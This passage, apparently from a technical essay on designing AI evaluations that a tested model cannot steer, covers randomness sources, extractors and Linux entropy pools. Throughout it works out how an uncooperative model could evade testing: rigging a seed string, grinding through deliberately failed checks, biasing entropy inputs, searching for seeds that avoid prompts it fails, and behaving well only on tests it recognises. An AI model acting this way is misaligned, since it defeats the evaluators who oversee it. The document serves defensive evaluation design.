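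No number of outputs can rule out deliberate steering. The writer might choose topics evenly while the evaluator is counting and differently when it writes the real test. It could also follow a hidden rule throughout, such as combining the date and the run number in its instructions and picking the topic with a calculation that only related models can reproduce. Each topic would come up about equally often, so the estimate would be close to 6 bits, yet a related model with the rule, the date and the run number could predict every choice. The estimate can reveal uneven choices, but it can't detect such a rule because it measures only how hard the choices are to guess from their frequencies.

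### Taking the choice away from the writer

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a remedy in which the model still makes the choice, but first writes a long random-looking string and then calculates its choice from it. For instance, it can add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one. Because the remainder depends on every character, biases in individual characters tend to cancel out.

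The method works well for cooperative models. Misaki and Akiba asked GPT-4o to toss a coin that should land heads 30% of the time. Without the method, its error score equaled that of a model that always answers tails, and the method reduced this error by 92%. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 used the method to choose among nine options with unequal probabilities. Their error scores were 11.5 and 18.1, close to the 13.7 of a pseudorandom generator.

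Misaki and Akiba also prove a bound on the remaining bias when the characters are independent. Let d be the distance of one character's remainder from a uniform choice, meaning the largest difference in probability for any set of remainders. With M options, where M is prime, and n characters that all have the same d, the distance of the final choice from uniform is at most:

**(√(M - 1) / 2) × (2d)^n**

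For 61 topics, 20 characters and a large bias of d = 0.25, this is about 0.000004. Another of their theorems allows each character to depend on earlier ones, but it requires a randomly chosen hash function, and every possible character must have some minimum probability at each step.

An uncooperative model can break these assumptions by writing 19 characters, working out their sum, and choosing a last character that gives the topic it wants. This takes no more skill than following the method honestly, and the string will still look random.

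Some of the evidence for the method is also of little use for judging whether a related model could predict the writer's output. In rock-paper-scissors, a model using the method held its average score near zero against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, but these programs had access only to past moves and could not run the model. In another experiment, Misaki and Akiba set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw, and found that longer reasoning produced more complex strings. But at zero temperature, someone with the same model and prompt should be able to reproduce even a complex string.

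The evaluator can instead use several unrelated writers. Smith found that even models from the same developer have different favourite names, so mixing writers should add variety. Suppose four writers each pick a favourite topic 25% of the time, and the evaluator chooses a writer at random for each prompt. If each writer has a different favourite that the others never pick, the most common topic comes up 6.25% of the time, which raises the min-entropy from 2 bits to 4. If all four share a favourite, the min-entropy stays at 2 bits.

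This remedy also limits the damage from an uncooperative writer. If one of the four always avoids scenarios on which the tested model fails, and the others' scenarios expose a failure 5% of the time, the chance that 100 prompts miss every failure rises from 0.6% to 2.2%. Increasing the sample to 135 prompts brings the chance back to 0.6%. It is hard to know whether the writers are unrelated, since models from different companies may have learned from similar text or from each other's outputs. The theory of extractors, which the next case introduces, covers how to combine several sources when at least one is sound.

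The strongest remedy is to use an outside seed to determine the important choices. The evaluator prepares lists of, say, 64 topics, 32 settings, 16 kinds of user and 8 writing styles. A cryptographic generator uses the seed to pick one entry from each list, and the writer only turns the combination into text. There are 262,144 combinations, so each prompt has 18 bits of min-entropy that don't depend on the writer, as long as the text follows the combination. An evaluator can do this with Meridian Labs' version of Bloom by adding the scenario files by hand.

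Ordinary code must make the choice, because random text in the prompt may have no effect. Smith put random characters or words before the request and told some of the models to let them influence the choice. This increased variety overall, but Opus 4.5 still answered "Marcus" 111 times in a row when each request began with a different string of 32 random characters. Misaki and Akiba also gave the model an outside string. This helped, but for unequal probabilities it worked less well than a string the model wrote itself, perhaps because a model can calculate more easily with its own strings. An outside string doesn't have this drawback if the evaluator's program does the calculation.

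An uncooperative writer still controls whatever the parameters leave open. It can make a scenario too easy, ignore the assigned topic or hide a signal in the wording, so the evaluator has to check each text against its parameters. If a text fails, the evaluator should keep the parameters and give them to another writer. Drawing new parameters would let the first writer reject combinations by deliberately failing the check, which is a form of grinding. A writer that can force 15 redraws can choose among 16 combinations, which gives it up to 4 bits of influence over the prompt. Having an unrelated model rephrase the text might remove hidden signals but could also add that model's own biases.

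### Unpredictable prompts that still look like tests

The main objection to all these remedies is that a model may not need to predict a prompt if it can recognise the prompt as a test. A scenario drawn with a perfect random source can still have an artificial setting or an implausible user. A model that behaves well whenever it notices such signs will pass, whichever scenarios the evaluator draws.

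Suppose a model would fail on 5% of scenarios in real use, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well on those. It then fails only 1% of tests, so it has a 37% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a sample, the same as if its developer had filled the pool with easy cases. If the model recognises every test, a sample of any size will miss these failures.

Gupta and colleagues found repeated signs that four of the 16 models in their benchmarks recognized they were being tested: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4. They warn that the problem could get worse if scenarios from Bloom end up in training data. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a model can often tell from artificial details that it is in a test. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports significant rates of this awareness. The models don't always put it into words, so Anthropic can't measure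 it fully by reading transcripts.

The effect on test results is less clear. When Gupta and colleagues removed transcripts with signs of awareness or other flaws from a test of Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of self-favouring behaviour rose only slightly. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, while most other results changed little. Suppression gives better evidence than searching transcripts for stated suspicions, since it doesn't rely on what the model writes. But it depends on whether the researchers found the right representations, and later models may behave differently.

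Making tests more realistic is a separate task from making them unpredictable. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced changes intended to make tests harder for the model to recognise, and the next version added an option to run them with the instructions and software used with the model in deployment. The current version of Bloom scores every transcript for realism and for signs that the model was aware of being tested, so an evaluator can see which scenarios look artificial.

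Random parameters can make a scenario less realistic, because a program that picks the topic, setting and user independently will sometimes produce combinations that rarely occur in practice. The evaluator can avoid this by weighting each combination by how often it occurs in real use, then using the outside seed to draw according to those weights. This gives the model no influence over the draw. The relevant deficit is the seed's, which remains zero, and the evaluator calculates the chance of missing a failure under the weighted distribution. Rare but dangerous situations may need extra weight, even if that makes some of them easier to recognise as tests.

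## A coin whose every toss can be slightly biased

An outside seed keeps a model from steering the choice of prompts only if the seed's bits are fair. Physical sources of randomness are rarely perfect, and a model on the same machine may make them worse, for example by timing its disk activity. Suppose the model can slightly bias every bit but can't fix or predict any of them. No fixed rule can then turn these bits into even one fair bit. An evaluator can still get a sound test by adding a second source of randomness, a short unbiased seed, or many more prompts.

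### The Santha-Vazirani source

Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani described this kind of source in 1986. It is a series of coin tosses that someone, called the adversary, can bias. Before each toss, the adversary looks at all the earlier results and picks the probability that the next toss comes up 1, anywhere between d and 1 - d. If d is 0.5, the coin is fair. If d is 0.4, the adversary can give the result it wants a 60% chance on every toss. The evaluator knows d but not the adversary's strategy.

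Any particular series of n tosses has a probability of at most (1 - d)^n, so the source has at least n × log2(1/(1 - d)) bits of min-entropy. With d = 0.4, that is at least 0.737 bits per toss, which leaves a deficit of up to 0.263 bits per toss.

An evaluator who picks every prompt directly with such tosses cannot make up for the bias by drawing more prompts. Each choice from a pool of about a million takes 20 tosses and can add as much as 5.3 bits of deficit, while an extra prompt offsets only 0.074 bits at a 5% failure rate. An adversary who can push each toss to just 50.13% cancels the benefit of extra prompts.

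The evaluator does much better by using the tosses only as the seed of a cryptographic generator, because the deficit then stops growing with the number of prompts. For a seed of 256 tosses, the evaluator has to add this many prompts to the original 100 to keep the chance of missing every failure below 0.6%:

| The adversary can push each toss to | Min-entropy of the seed | Deficit | Prompts to add |
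|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 248.7 bits | 7.3 bits | 99 |
| 55% | 220.8 bits | 35.2 bits | 476 |
| 60% | 188.7 bits | 67.3 bits | 910 |
| 70% | 131.7 bits | 124.3 bits | 1,680 |

As before, these figures assume a strong generator and apply only to protection against a rare event. An evaluator who uses a coin to decide which of two models gets the harder half of a test needs a fair coin, and lengthening the test doesn't remove the coin's bias.

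### Why no fixed rule gives a fair bit

Take any rule that turns n tosses into one bit, and suppose its more common output is 1, so it outputs 1 for at least half of the 2^n possible series. The adversary assigns a weight of 1 - d to each series that yields 1 and a weight of d to every other series, then aims to produce each series with probability proportional to its weight. If exactly half of the series yield 1, the output is 1 with probability 1 - d. If more than half do, the probability is higher.

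We still have to show that the adversary can do this by biasing single tosses within the permitted range. After any earlier results, as many series continue with a 1 as with a 0. No series weighs more than (1 - d)/d times as much as any other, so the total weight of one group is at most (1 - d)/d times that of the other. The next toss must therefore come up 1 with a probability between d and 1 - d, which is the range the adversary may choose from.

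With d = 0.4, the adversary can thus bias the output of any one-bit rule to 60%, however many tosses the rule uses. If the rule takes the majority of three tosses, for example, the adversary can give each of the four sequences with at least two 1s a probability of 15%, and each of the other four a probability of 10%. To do so, it makes the first toss come up 1 with probability 55% and never needs to bias a later toss beyond 60%.

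Some rules are even easier to bias than the proof requires. If the adversary pushes every toss towards 1, the majority of three tosses is 1 in 64.8% of cases, and the majority of 101 tosses is 1 in about 98%. Checking whether the sum of the tosses is even works better, but an adversary who waits for the last toss still gets the result it wants 60% of the time.

John von Neumann's trick for getting fair bits from a biased coin also fails. It takes the tosses in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. If the tosses are independent and equally biased, 01 and 10 are equally likely, so the output is fair. But a Santha-Vazirani adversary can bias the two tosses in a pair differently. To make an output of 1 more likely, it biases the first toss towards 1 and the second towards 0. The pair 10 then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and 01 has 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Among the pairs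 that are kept, 69% give a 1, compared with at most 60% for a raw toss.

The proof implies less harm for rare events. If the adversary puts the higher weight on the seeds that miss every failing prompt, a 0.6% chance of drawing such a seed rises to about 0.9%. A particular rule may be more vulnerable, but the proof doesn't rule out one that limits the increase to a small factor. Goodman, Li and Zuckerman (2024) recount in *Improved Condensers for Chor-Goldreich Sources* that researchers long thought such sources useless without added randomness. That changed in 2023, when a deterministic condenser showed that a fixed rule can leave only a small deficit, though it can't remove the deficit entirely.

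### Two independent sources

If the evaluator has several independent sources of random bits and at least one is perfectly fair, adding them bit by bit, without carrying, gives a fair result whatever the others contain. The evaluator doesn't need to know which source is fair. Adding them also reduces the bias when all of them are biased. If adversaries can push each of two sources to 60%, they can push the sum only to 52%, because the two bits agree with a probability of at most 0.6² + 0.4².

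A better method, which Benny Chor and Oded Goldreich analysed in the 1980s, gets a nearly perfect bit from only two flawed sources. The evaluator takes n bits from each source, multiplies them position by position and adds up the products. The output is 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. This operation is called the inner product. For example, 1011 and 1101 both have a 1 in the first and last positions, so the sum is 2 and the output is 0.

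To see why it works, imagine a table with a row for every possible string from one source and a column for every string from the other. Each cell holds +1 if the inner product is even and -1 if it is odd. Any two different rows agree in exactly half of their cells. This makes it impossible for a large block of the table to contain mostly one sign. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the cells in a block of A rows and B columns add up to at most the square root of A × B × 2^n in absolute value. Dividing by the number of cells gives the largest possible bias, meaning the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1:

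**bias ≤ √(2^n / (A × B))**

A source with k bits of min-entropy behaves at worst like a uniform choice from 2^k strings. If n = 1,000 and each source has 600 bits of min-entropy, A and B are both 2^600. The bias is then at most the square root of 2^(1000 - 1200), or 2^(-100).

This bound is useful only if the two min-entropies add up to more than n. Santha-Vazirani sources with d = 0.4 easily meet this condition, since 1,000 tosses from each have 737 bits of min-entropy, and the bias is below 2^(-236). Vazirani showed that the method yields a nearly perfect bit from two independent sources of this type at any level of bias short of full control, as *Device Independent Random Number Generation* (2015) reports. To get a 128-bit seed, the evaluator can repeat the procedure 128 times, using fresh tosses from both sources each time.

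Other weak sources may have less than half a bit of min-entropy per bit, and theorists spent decades trying to use them. Li (2026) traces this history in *Asymptotically Optimal Two Source Extractors for Arbitrary Constant Entropy Rate*. Jean Bourgain lowered the required min-entropy per bit to slightly below one half in 2005, and Mark Lewko lowered it to close to 4/9 in 2019. Eshan Chattopadhyay and David Zuckerman's 2016 method needed only a fixed power of log n in total, but it produced a single bit with an error that shrinks like a power of 1/n. By 2023 Li had reduced the requirement to a multiple of log n, the lowest possible order, with one output bit and a constant error.

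Such errors are too large for cryptography, where an attacker may try billions of times. An evaluator could tolerate them more easily, because an error of 0.1% adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of missing every failure. But one bit is not enough to choose a set of prompts.

Li's 2026 result overcomes both limits for sources whose min-entropy is any fixed fraction of their length, even 1%. The output is almost as long as the min-entropy of the two sources together, and the error shrinks exponentially with n. The method first turns each source into a table with a fixed number of rows, most of which have nearly full min-entropy. It then uses an extractor for nearly perfect sources to combine matching rows of the two tables, and merges the results. This alone guarantees only that the output is not constant on large sets of inputs. But the function has a simple algebraic form. If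 such a function had a noticeable bias, it would give the same output on a large block of inputs, which the first guarantee rules out. Dean Doron and Jesse Goodman independently reached even lower min-entropies, with a larger error.

These theorems hold for sufficiently large n and contain constants that nobody has worked out for practical sizes, so an evaluator with 1,000 bits can't rely on them. Older methods are closer to being usable. Ran Raz's extractor needs a min-entropy rate above one half in only one source and very little min-entropy in the other. *An efficient construction of Raz's two-source randomness extractor with improved parameters* (Foreman, Wooltorton and colleagues, 2025) makes it more practical.

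All these methods fail if the adversary knows one source while it influences the other. If the model reads the second string before it biases the tosses of the first, it knows which tosses count towards the inner product. It can then bias the last of these to get the output it wants 60% of the time. An evaluator who combines timing noise from a computer with a lottery result should therefore record the timing noise before the lottery draw.

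### A short clean seed

An evaluator who has some fair bits already can use them to clean a much larger supply of flawed ones. The tool is a family of hash functions, each of which turns a string of n bits into m bits. The family must be *universal*: for any two different strings, a randomly chosen function gives both the same output with a probability of at most 2^(-m). The clean seed selects the function. The *leftover hash lemma* then guarantees:

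**If the source has k bits of min-entropy and is independent of the seed, the output is within ½ × 2^(-(k - m)/2) of uniform, even for someone who knows the seed.**

The distance here is the largest change in the probability of any event. With 300 bits of min-entropy and 128 output bits, it is ½ × 2^(-86), or 2^(-87).

The proof works by bounding the probability of a collision. If two independent draws from the source go through the same randomly chosen function, their outputs agree either because the draws were identical, which has probability at most 2^(-k), or because the function mapped different strings to the same output, which has probability at most 2^(-m). Uniform outputs would collide with probability 2^(-m), so the excess is at most 2^(-k), or a fraction 2^(m - k) of the ideal value. A distribution with so few extra collisions must be close to uniform, and its distance from uniform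 is at most half the square root of that fraction.

If an adversary can bias each toss to 60%, 408 tosses supply 300 bits of min-entropy. A simple universal family multiplies the tosses by a table of bits with 128 rows and 408 columns, where all the bits along each diagonal are the same. The first row and first column determine the whole table, so the seed has 535 bits. Extraction under the lemma always loses some min-entropy, and here it loses 172 bits. An evaluator who accepts an error of one in a million needs only 166 bits of min-entropy to get 128 output bits.

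The seed takes 535 fair bits and each draw produces only 128, but the evaluator can reuse the seed for many draws. The errors add up, so a thousand draws have a total error of about 2^(-77). If the flaws in a hardware source were already set when the evaluator drew the seed, the evaluator can publish the seed without making the output predictable. Against a live adversary, such as a model that might read the seed, the evaluator must keep it secret until the source has produced its bits.

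Xun and Zuckerman (2024) note in *Near-Optimal Averaging Samplers and Matrix Samplers* that extractors based on the lemma use seeds far longer than necessary. The best possible length is about log2(n - k) plus twice log2 of one over the error, which is about 181 bits in the example, up to an additive constant. Xun and Zuckerman came within a small factor of this length for sources with high min-entropy, and Doron and Ribeiro (2024), in *Nearly-Linear Time Seeded Extractors with Short Seeds*, built short-seed extractors that are also fast. Saving a few hundred bits hardly matters to an evaluator who needs one 128-bit seed, but it becomes essential when there is no clean seed at all.

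### Every seed at once

An evaluator without a clean seed can draw one string from the flawed source and run the extractor on it with every possible seed. Each output corresponds to a prompt in the pool. The evaluator gives the model all the resulting prompts and calculates the share of failures. The string from the source is the only random input.

Zuckerman showed in 1997 that this average is reliable for all but a few strings, and *Condensing and Extracting Against Online Adversaries* (2024) reproduces the argument. Suppose the extractor has error e on every source with k bits of min-entropy. Call a string misleading if its average is more than e below the model's true failure rate. If there were 2^k misleading strings, a source that chose uniformly among them would have k bits of min-entropy, so the extractor would have to produce prompts whose failure rate is within e of the true one.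 But every string in this source gives an average that is more than e too low, so the overall average is also more than e too low. This contradiction means there are fewer than 2^k misleading strings.

Misleading strings make up less than a fraction 2^(k - n) of all n-bit strings, which is how *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017) states the result. The adversary may know every misleading string and aim for them. But if the real source has 20 bits more min-entropy than the extractor needs, each string has a probability of at most 2^(-(k + 20)), so the adversary hits a misleading one with a probability below 2^(-20), about one in a million. An evaluator who also worries about averages that are too high has to double this bound.

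Cryptographers can't use this method, because a protocol needs one key and can't run with all of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that a randomised algorithm can run with every seed and take the majority answer. Testing a model is like running such an algorithm, since the evaluator can usually ask as many questions as the budget allows.

The main weakness of this method is the number of prompts it needs. A seed of b bits requires 2^b prompts, so the family of hash functions with 535-bit seeds is useless here. Even the best possible extractor needs about (n - k)/e² seeds, up to a constant factor. Suppose the adversary can bias each toss in a string of 256 to 60%. The string then has 188 bits of min-entropy, so the extractor must work with 168 to leave the margin of 20. To be sure of seeing at least one failure when the true rate is above 5%, the evaluator can set e to 5%, which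 requires about (256 - 168)/0.05², or 35,000, prompts. With e at 1%, the number rises to 880,000, and the evaluator might as well test the whole pool of a million.

The methods that researchers can construct need somewhat more. Xun and Zuckerman start with a long list of prompts from an extractor and use a few more bits of the source to pick a much smaller part of the list. Their method uses close to the minimum number of prompts, and the number of random bits is within a constant factor of the least possible.

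A cryptographic generator seeded with the same 256 tosses needs far fewer prompts, about 1,180, to keep the chance of missing every failure below one in a million. That figure assumes the generator is as strong as cryptographers believe, whereas Zuckerman's argument needs no unproved assumption. Most evaluators already trust such generators for much more valuable things than a test sample, so they have little reason to use 35,000 prompts, and even less if a person has to read each answer.

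### Sources produced by efficient programs

Before each toss, the adversary in the impossibility proof has to work out how the rule would treat every possible continuation, but a real model has limited computing time. In 2000 Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan asked whether a fixed rule could work if the whole source, including any adversary, is a program of limited size that runs on fair bits. They called such sources *samplable*.

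The extraction rule must take longer to compute than the source. Otherwise the program that generates the source could draw a string, run the rule on it and draw again whenever the result was unwanted. This attack, called grinding, defeats any one-bit rule while lowering the source's min-entropy by at most one bit. The condition is awkward for an evaluator because the rule needs more computing time than everything that shapes the source, which may include the tested model.

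*Near Optimal Extractors for Samplable Sources under Nondeterministic Hardness* (Ball, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) explains how Trevisan and Vadhan's construction works. The evaluator takes the first half of the source's string and applies a function that is too hard for the source's program to compute. The result and the full string then go into a two-source extractor, which is designed for independent inputs. Here the string determines both inputs, but the program can't exploit the connection without computing the hard function. If the output were noticeably biased, one could use the bias to build a small circuit that guesses the function's values correctly more often than its assumed hardness allows.

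The construction therefore depends on the unproven assumption that some problem in E requires circuits of exponential size, even if the circuits have extra powers. E is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(O(n)) for inputs of length n. Trevisan and Vadhan assumed this for circuits with very strong extra powers. In 2023 Marshall Ball and colleagues weakened the assumption, so that it only has to hold for *nondeterministic* circuits, which may guess a solution and only have to check it. Both results need sources with nearly full min-entropy.

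In 2025 and 2026 researchers lowered that requirement sharply. In *Extractors for samplable distributions* (2026), Oh and Shaltiel used a different hardness assumption to extract one bit from sources whose min-entropy is only a multiple of log n. They replaced the second input of a two-source extractor with the table of values of a hard function. In May 2026, Ball and colleagues reported that, under the assumption about nondeterministic circuits, they could extract nearly all the min-entropy from sources that have only a power of log n.

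*Multiplicative and Additive Extractors for Low Entropy Samplable Sources Under Reduced Assumptions*, published in November by the same four researchers and Ronen Shaltiel, reaches that level only with a stronger assumption or a slower extractor. Under the assumption about nondeterministic circuits, its efficient extractor needs min-entropy of n^a, for any fixed a above zero. The paper lists nearly full min-entropy as the previous record under that assumption and does not count the May result, so the November figures are safer to use.

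The November work also offers a *multiplicative* extractor, which raises the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^t, where e is about 2.718 and t is small. This guarantee suits evaluators well because it remains useful for very rare events, whereas an ordinary extractor adds a small error that can be much larger than the event's probability. If t is 0.1, the deficit is at most 0.14 bits, and two extra prompts make up for it. The extractors in both 2026 papers by Ball and colleagues still work if an efficient program has revealed part of the string to the model, as long as enough min-entropy remains.

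Assumptions of this kind looked less secure after October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) for n variables, which is only slightly less than exponential. A weaker hypothesis from 1990 is consistent with these algorithms and preserves most of the old lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents.

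The refutation doesn't affect extractors for samplable sources, as the November work notes. Nondeterministic circuits can already guess the solution to a 3-SAT problem, so finding it faster doesn't let them solve the hardest problems in E. OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, from the same autumn, shows that randomness adds no power to programs with very little memory. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's proofs, notes that the proof doesn't use a pseudorandom generator, so it offers evaluators no new way to stretch a seed.

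The hardness assumptions are still far from proven. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that even one problem in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the length of the input.

For some narrower classes of sources, extractors need no such assumption. *Quadratic Extractors* (Chandrasekaran, Goodman and Zuckerman, 2026) handles sources in which each bit is a quadratic function of hidden fair bits, and reduces the required min-entropy from almost n to a power of log n. An evaluator would need a good reason to believe a model's influence has this form.

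### What tests of a source can't confirm

Every method in this case assumes a minimum level of min-entropy, and most also need independence between sources or between source and seed. Statistical tests can show that a source is bad, but they can't prove that either condition holds.

An adversary could leave the first 999 of 1,000 tosses alone and bias only the last, so that the number of 1s is even in 60% of cases. Any 999 of the tosses are then fair and independent, so an evaluator who collected many such series could detect the bias only by checking how often the total over all 1,000 positions is even. The adversary could have chosen any other set of positions, and there are about 2^1000 sets to check. Worse, a source that secretly runs a cryptographic generator passes every feasible test, yet has no min-entropy for someone who knows its seed. Some quantum experiments can certify unpredictability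 from their own results, but only under further assumptions about the devices.

Dependence between two sources can be just as hard to detect. Suppose the first source produces 1,000 fair bits, and the second chooses evenly among all strings whose inner product with the first is even. Each source passes any test on its own, and together they have 1,999 bits of min-entropy out of 2,000, but their inner product modulo 2 is always 0. Such a dependence requires some channel between the sources, so the evaluator must check who could read one source before the other had finished, and whether the same software handles both.

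The evaluator can guard against overestimating min-entropy by collecting more tosses. If 0.737 bits per toss seems optimistic, assuming 0.5 raises the number of tosses needed for 300 bits of min-entropy from 408 to 600, which takes little extra effort. Longer strings do not protect against dependence between the two sources, because a second source that depends on the first can make the inner product an even number whatever the length.

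## An operating system's entropy pool with a hostile contributor

Most test harnesses have no physical source of randomness of their own, so they usually get seeds from the operating system, which collects unpredictable events on the machine in an *entropy pool* and derives random numbers from them. If the harness runs on the same machine as the agent under test, the agent causes some of those events. The agent can't use them to steer the seed unless it also knows the rest of the pool, and an agent with that knowledge could usually interfere with the test more directly.

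### How Linux fills and uses its entropy pool

In version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the entropy pool is a running hash. The kernel feeds each event into BLAKE2s, a cryptographic hash function whose 256-bit result depends on everything that went in. An agent can affect some of these inputs:

| Input | What the kernel adds | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts (signals from devices to the processor) | A fast counter's reading and the address of the interrupted code | Cause network or disk traffic |
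| Disk requests | The counter's reading and the disk's number | Read or write files at chosen moments |
| Keyboard and mouse | The counter's reading and the type of event | Nothing, unless it controls a virtual keyboard or mouse |
| Startup data | Serial numbers, network addresses, clock time | Look up or guess some of it |
| The processor's random number instruction | 256 bits from a circuit on the chip | Nothing |
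| Data that programs write to the entropy pool | Whatever the program supplies | Choose every bit |

The agent can't determine what the kernel records by choosing when to read a file, because the counter advances billions of times a second and the agent can't time its actions that precisely. When it writes to the entropy pool, it controls exactly what it writes, but not the pool's other inputs.

To derive output, the kernel reads 256 bits from the processor's random-number instruction, finishes the hash of the entropy pool and hashes the two together. One result restarts the pool, and another becomes the key for ChaCha, a cryptographic generator. ChaCha serves every program that asks for random numbers and overwrites its key after each request, so someone who reads the memory later can't work out earlier outputs.

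*Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* (Donenfeld, 2022), written by the generator's maintainer, describes a schedule in which the kernel first makes a new key after five seconds, then at increasing intervals of up to five minutes. An event the agent causes can therefore affect the harness's seed only if the kernel makes a new key between the event and the harness's request.

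### A contributor who knows the other inputs

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2014) that adding another source to a hash can do harm, contrary to what programmers often assume. In his example, a system computes a random number as H(x, y, z), where H is a hash function, x and y are perfectly random, and z comes from a malicious device that can read both x and y. The device tries random values of z until the hash starts with four zero bits, which takes 16 tries on average, and then submits that z. Checking x and y wouldn't reveal the attack, because the device doesn't change them.

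In general, fixing b bits takes about 2^b tries. Passing the hash through a generator doesn't help, because the device can compute the generator's output too. The device can also replace the zeros with a pattern derived from a secret key, so that nobody without the key can tell its outputs from random ones.

An agent trying to escape a test could search through candidate values of z without needing to fix particular bits. For each candidate, it would compute the resulting seed, derive the sample of prompts, and stop when the sample contained no prompt that it fails. It would need the prompts, the harness's code and a good idea of which prompts it fails. For a sample of 100 prompts and a 5% failure rate, the search takes 169 tries on average, or 7.4 bits of influence. Each further bit lets the agent avoid failures on another 13.5 prompts.

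How many candidate inputs the agent can try depends on how long it has between learning the other inputs and submitting its own. The following figures assume it tries a million candidates a second. Most take little work to check, since the agent can discard a candidate at the first failing prompt, which comes up after 20 prompts on average.

| Time to search | Candidates | Bits of influence | Longest test it could expect to pass without a failure |
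|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 | 10.0 | 135 prompts |
| 1 second | 1 million | 19.9 | 269 prompts |
| 1 minute | 60 million | 25.8 | 349 prompts |
| 1 hour | 3.6 billion | 31.7 | 429 prompts |
| 18 hours | 65 billion | 35.9 | 485 prompts |

To keep the chance of escape below 0.6%, the evaluator has to add the number of prompts in the last column to the original 100. A test of 600 prompts would keep the chance below that limit even after an 18-hour search on one machine.

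Bernstein suggests making the hash slow. If each try takes a second, an attacker gets only 3,600 tries in an hour, which is 11.8 bits or 160 prompts, while the evaluator runs the hash once and waits one second. He also recommends reading the least suspicious sources last, so that a malicious device has to submit its value before it can read the others. This fails if the last source is the malicious one.

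His main recommendation is to collect randomness once and derive everything else from it deterministically. If the agent could make a new contribution before the harness picked each prompt, it would need to retry only when the next prompt was one it fails. That would take about 1.05 tries per prompt, or 248 for a test of 236 prompts. If a single seed determines all 236 prompts, the agent needs about 181,000 tries to find a seed that selects only prompts it passes.

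Hashing in more sources protects against a contributor that doesn't know them. If another input x is unpredictable to the contributor choosing z, the result is equally unpredictable for every z, so the contributor can't tell which z would produce a result it wants. But a contributor that knows all the other inputs can hash them once, store the intermediate result and try each z from there, so a hundred additional sources wouldn't slow the search.

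Even a little hidden randomness makes the search much harder. If one fair bit stays hidden until the agent has submitted z, there are two possible seeds, and both must give a sample without failures. For 100 prompts, finding such a z takes about 28,500 tries instead of 169. Two hidden bits raise the number to about 800 million, and three to about 7 × 10^17. The agent could settle for a lower chance of success, but with 128 hidden bits, searching gives it practically no advantage. *Robust Pseudo-Random Number Generators with Input Secure Against Side-Channel Attacks* (Abdalla, Belaïd and colleagues, 2015) studies the intermediate case, in which an attacker continuously learns part of the data.

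### What the formal models guarantee

Barak and Halevi (2005) gave the first formal model of such generators in *A Model and Architecture for Pseudo-Random Generation and Applications to /dev/random*. Their attacker can request outputs, influence the data that refreshes the generator, and read or replace its internal state. They prove that while the state is secret, the output looks random even to someone who controls all the new data. Their generator condenses each input to a short string, XORs it into the state, and runs the result through a cryptographic generator. Because the secret state is uniformly random, the result of the XOR is too, whatever data the attacker supplies. By the same reasoning, an agent gains nothing by flooding a well-filled entropy pool whose contents it doesn't know.

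After an attacker reads the state, the generator needs new inputs to recover. No deterministic function extracts randomness from every source with high min-entropy, so Barak and Halevi's proof covers only a family of sources on which the chosen extraction function works. That family excludes, for example, a source that produces only inputs for which the first output bit is 0, which is Bernstein's attack with b = 1.

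Dodis, Pointcheval and colleagues, in *Security Analysis of Pseudo-Random Number Generators with Input* (2013), also required a generator to recover when randomness arrives slowly. They call a generator *robust* if it meets this requirement and the earlier ones. A simplified version of Barak and Halevi's construction fails the new requirement. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each input is all zeros or all ones. The generator then adds one of two fixed strings to its state each time. Two copies of the same string cancel out, so after a thousand tosses an attacker who knew the starting state has only two possible states to check.

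The Linux generator of the time, in version 3.7.8, was not robust either. It had two separate weaknesses:

- **Estimating entropy.** The kernel judged an event's unpredictability by its timing alone. It credited irregular events with up to 11 bits each, even if an attacker could predict them completely, and credited perfectly regular events with nothing, even if they carried 64 random bits. An attacker who knew the state could feed in about 300 predictable events, after which the kernel considered its entropy pool full and ignored nearly all new input.
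- **Mixing inputs.** The mixing function was linear, meaning that it combined bits only by adding them without carrying. Dodis and colleagues constructed a series of inputs that contained any desired amount of randomness but never left more than one bit of it in the entropy pool.

Both attacks assume the attacker has learned or set the state, and Dodis and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could use them in practice.

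Linux has since removed most of these weaknesses. In version 5.18, Donenfeld replaced the linear mixing function with BLAKE2s. He had shown that if the old entropy pool's contents leaked, an attacker could choose inputs that reset it to zero, and a standard solver found such inputs in a few seconds on his laptop. The kernel also no longer discards inputs when its entropy estimate reaches the maximum, and after startup it counts entropy only until it has collected 256 bits. During that period, it still estimates the entropy of disk and keyboard events from their timing. Donenfeld acknowledges that one malicious source could account for almost the entire count, but an agent usually starts work after the count is complete.

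Researchers disagree about whether a generator should keep taking in new randomness. Bernstein advises stopping once the system has one good 256-bit key, because each addition gives a malicious source another chance to influence the output. *Seedless Fruit is the Sweetest* (Coretti, Dodis and colleagues, 2019) argues that the generator should never stop, since the system may need to recover after an attacker has read its state. A test harness needs only one seed, so it can follow Bernstein's advice whatever the operating system does.

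### Sources that depend on the seed

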